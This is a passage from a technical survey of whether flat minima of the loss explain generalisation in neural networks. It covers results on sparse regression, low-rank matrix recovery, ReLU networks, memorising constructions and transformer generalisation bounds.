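Without the factor $\rho^2$, average sharpness is 3 for the sparse coefficient vector $(3,0,0,0)$ and 4 for the dense vector $(1,1,1,1)$, while worst-case sharpness is 3 for the sparse vector and 1 for the dense one. The sparse vector is therefore flatter on average, but the dense vector is flatter in the worst case. Which measure predicts test error better depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse or dense. Ordinary adaptive sharpness, where each change is proportional to the weight, uses the squared coefficients. Its average is 9 for the sparse vector and 4 for the dense one, and its worst case is 9 and 1, so both versions are lower for the dense vector.

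The assumption about the inputs is strong, because with such inputs only one coefficient vector fits the data. The average measure depends only on the diagonal of the Hessian, so its formula also holds for correlated inputs of equal size. For example, both vectors fit a training set with inputs $(1,1,0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,0,0.87,-0.87)$ and answers 3 and 0. Their average sharpness is still 3 and 4, but their worst-case sharpness is now 3 and 2.5, which no longer equals the largest coefficient.

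Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks with 200 inputs, where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The rescaled average sharpness closely followed the sum of the absolute values of the learned coefficients. The rank correlation between this sharpness and test loss was about 0.8, so sharpness correctly ordered roughly 90% of pairs of networks. Average and worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in opposite orders.

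### Recovering a low-rank matrix

One of the most complete positive results uses a similar sum of sizes. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) consider an unknown $d_1\times d_2$ matrix $M$ of low rank $r$. The training data are $m$ measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model is a product $LR^\top$, equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer of $r$ or more units, so many different matrices may fit the measurements.

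Their measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, with the curvature for $L$ divided by $d_1$ and the curvature for $R$ divided by $d_2$. In the two-weight network, the trace $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2|ab|$. Similarly, the sum of the squared entries of $L$ and $R$ is at least twice the sum of the singular values of $LR^\top$. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, and the rank is the number that aren't zero. The flattest solution therefore minimises the sum of the singular values of a slightly reweighted matrix. This favours low rank, just as minimising the sum of coefficients' absolute values favours few nonzero coefficients.

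In one simple example, a network learns to complete a 2 × 2 matrix of ones from three of its entries, with half the sum of squared errors on those entries as the loss. The flattest solution, measured by the trace of the loss Hessian, correctly fills the gap with 1 and has a trace of 6. The lowest possible trace is 6.93 if the network fills the gap with 0, and 8 if it fills it with 2.

For measurements with random, normally distributed weights, Ding and colleagues prove that every flattest solution recovers $M$ exactly, with high probability, once $m$ exceeds a constant times $r(d_1+d_2)$. This threshold is close to the minimum, since a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 has 10,000 entries but only 396 free numbers, and $r(d_1+d_2)$ is 400. They also prove exact recovery when a few entries of the matrix are corrupted, and zero test error for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. When the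 data are a random selection of the matrix's entries, they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact there too.

These results depend on the true matrix having low rank. If it had many large singular values, a preference for low rank could lead to the wrong solution. The theorems also apply only to the flattest solutions and don't show that training finds them.

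### Large steps keep a function simple

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, start from the stability limit of gradient descent instead. They study networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss. The graph of such a network is a line with kinks, where each hidden unit can add one kink. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, kink $k$ is at $x_k$ and changes the slope by $\Delta_k$, then

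$$\sum_k g(x_k)\,|\Delta_k|\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{2}-\frac12+\sqrt{2L},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue and $L$ the training loss. The weight $g$ depends on the training inputs. It is largest near the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the ends. At a solution where gradient descent is stable, $\lambda_1$ is at most $2/\eta$, so a larger learning rate $\eta$ forces the function to be simpler.

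For evenly spread inputs, $g$ is about 0.14 at $x=0$ and 0.00017 at $x=0.9$. With $\eta=0.1$ and zero training loss, the right-hand side is 9.5, so a kink at $x=0$ can change the slope by at most 68, but one at $x=0.9$ could change it by up to 55,000. The theorem therefore constrains the function only weakly near the ends of the data.

Rescaling can't lower the top eigenvalue below the minimum set by the kinks, so a flat solution must be simple, though the converse doesn't hold.

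Suppose the labels are noisy. Fitting all $n$ labels exactly takes about $n$ kinks. Neighbouring inputs are about $2/n$ apart, so each kink changes the slope by an amount proportional to $n$, and the total size of these changes grows as $n^2$. Gradient descent can stay at such a solution only if its learning rate is no more than about $1/n^2$.

Qiao and colleagues use this to prove that stable solutions can't overfit in the interior of the data, such as the middle two thirds of evenly spread inputs. With $n$ training points, the generalisation gap there shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared error against the true function shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$. This is essentially the best possible rate for functions of this kind, and ten times as much data cuts the error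 bound by a factor of about 6.

They don't prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that fits this well, although it did in their experiments over a wide range of learning rates. If the learning rate is too large, the learned function can't bend enough to follow the true one, so test error first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases.

### A different loss, or more inputs

Changing the loss removes this guarantee. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, keep the same network but train it to separate two classes, labelled 1 and −1, with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. For $n$ evenly spaced inputs and any labels at all, they construct a network whose output is $\gamma$ on every example labelled 1 and $-\gamma$ on every example labelled −1. Its top eigenvalue is at most a constant times

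$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

With 100 examples, this expression is 4.5 at $\gamma=10$ and 0.0004 at $\gamma=20$. As with other confident classifiers, the landscape gets flatter as $\gamma$ grows, although the function gets steeper. Fitting noisy labels exactly always leads to a sharp solution with squared loss, but can lead to an arbitrarily flat one with logistic loss.

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate didn't reach these solutions in Qiao and Wang's experiments, especially with more data. Qiao and Wang prove two weaker guarantees that may help to explain this, each of which needs an assumption besides flatness. The first is that the generalisation gap stays small if the weights don't grow too fast with the number of examples. The second is that if the test loss is approaching the best possible value, flatness ensures that it does so at a nearly optimal rate across the region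 where the true probabilities aren't close to 0 or 1.

Adding input variables weakens the guarantee even for squared loss. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports an experiment on networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on 512 examples at a learning rate of 0.5. As the number of input variables rose from one to six, the training loss fell but the error against the true function rose.

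The paper attributes this to "neural shattering", in which many hidden units are active on only a small part of the data. The Hessian averages over all examples, so a unit that is active on only a few adds little curvature even if its weights are large. When the input is one-dimensional, the kinks of such units must lie near the two ends of the data. In higher dimensions, much more of the data can lie near the edge, which leaves room for many such units. For example, the outer tenth of the radius contains 10% of an interval but 47% of a six-dimensional ball.

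Raising the learning rate made the shattering worse in a test with five inputs. A larger share of the units became active on only a few examples, and the weights of the units that stayed active grew. With one input, a larger learning rate makes the function simpler, but with several inputs the network can partly avoid this constraint.

### Networks that memorise at the lowest possible trace

The extreme case is a unit active on only one training example. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that a network made entirely of such units can be as flat as any network that fits the data. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The paper uses squared loss and measures sharpness by the trace.

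The lowest possible trace is easy to work out for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with a bias (an added constant). For half the squared error at zero training loss, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. If a unit has value $h$ on an example and output weight $a$, its contribution for that example is

$$h^2+(d+1)\,a^2\;\ge\;2\sqrt{d+1}\;|ah|.$$

The terms $ah$ of all the active units must add up to 1 or −1, so the trace is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$. For 30 inputs this is 11.1, and two very different networks reach it:

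- One has four hidden units, each active for one combination of the first two inputs. It is right on every input.
- The other has one hidden unit for each training example, active on that example alone. It outputs zero on everything else.

With 100 training examples, the memorising network fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs, but its trace doesn't distinguish it from the network that has learned the rule.

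In a network without biases, the boundary of each unit's active region passes through the origin, so for almost any input $x$ a unit is active on either $x$ or $-x$. A unit therefore can't be active on only one example once there are many more examples than input dimensions. Wen and colleagues prove that with somewhat more than $d\log d$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, every flattest solution of such a network generalises.

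They also trained four kinds of network using SAM on one example at a time. The two kinds of normalisation in the table are simplified versions that rescale the hidden units without subtracting a mean.

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find a solution that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
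| Biases and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation needs a special training set, but SAM also succeeded without one. Adding biases to the hidden layer changes both whether all the flattest solutions generalise and whether SAM finds one that does. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions memorise, yet SAM found one that generalises. A low trace alone can't explain this, and Wen and colleagues don't know what else is responsible.

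### Are the failures due to artificial data?

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that more realistic data restore the link. They use normally distributed inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space, which is called a multi-index model. There are as many examples as inputs, and the network has at least as many hidden units as examples. To remove the effect of rescaling, they take the lowest trace that rescaling can give each network. For ReLU units with incoming weights of length one, they estimate this as roughly proportional to

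$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j|,$$

where $a_j$ are the output weights, so the measure is again a sum of sizes.

If a ReLU network fits the data with hidden weights that are almost perpendicular to the relevant directions, its trace is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the minimum, even after the best rescaling. All the flattest solutions have a small test loss if a similar network can closely represent the target and the labels contain very little noise. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units, the noise must have a standard deviation below roughly 0.0007, compared with about 1 for the signal.

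The memorising construction requires every training example to be a corner of the smallest convex region containing them all. Vardhan and colleagues write that it therefore doesn't apply to their data. But $d$ normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions are almost certainly all corners, just as three points in a plane form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

The memorising network therefore exists for their data too. Suppose the target is a single ReLU unit, without noise, and the network has biases. A network that uses just that unit has a trace of about $\sqrt d$. By the same calculation as for Wen and colleagues' data, a memorising network has a trace of about $0.8\sqrt d$, so it is flatter, even though for large $d$ it outputs zero on almost every new input.

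The estimate based on output weights seems to assume that each hidden unit responds to the training examples much as it would to new ones, which isn't true of a unit that memorises. The conclusions are more convincing for networks whose hidden weights aren't fitted to individual examples. Vardhan and colleagues experimented with such networks, drawing the hidden weights at random and fitting only the output weights. For targets close to their assumptions, the flattest solution generalised in every case except a ReLU network learning a single direction.

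### A transformer bound with sharpness and weight size

The last result adds the size of the weights to the measure. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) studies small transformers that compute functions of $T$ bits. Each function is a weighted sum of $\omega$ terms, and each term depends on whether the number of ones among $D$ chosen bits is even or odd.

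They first write down the weights of a transformer that computes such a function exactly. The trace of its Hessian is at most a constant times $\omega D^3$, so doubling the number of bits per term can multiply this limit by eight. They then assume that training finds a solution with zero training loss whose weight norm and Hessian trace (averaged over small random changes to the weights) are no larger than those of their construction. This assumption gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the test loss that gets worse as $\omega$ and $D$ grow.

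The assumption held in the experiments, where the trace and weight norm of trained transformers were roughly 100 times smaller than those of the construction. The measured generalisation gap also grew with $\omega$ and $D$, consistent with the bound.

The bound is loose. For functions of 20 bits with ten terms of two bits each, the fully proved version needs about two billion training examples to be informative, far more than the roughly one million possible inputs. A version that replaces one term of the proof with a measurement is informative at 8,192 examples.

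Lintilhac and Shaikh also apply the method to chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The task is to decide whether the number of ones among $T$ bits is even or odd. In a single pass, the function to be computed is one term with $D=T$, and the bound on the error grows exponentially with $T$. If the model works through the bits one at a time, each step needs only two bits and the bound grows linearly. This may be one reason intermediate steps help, but an upper bound can't prove that a single pass fails.
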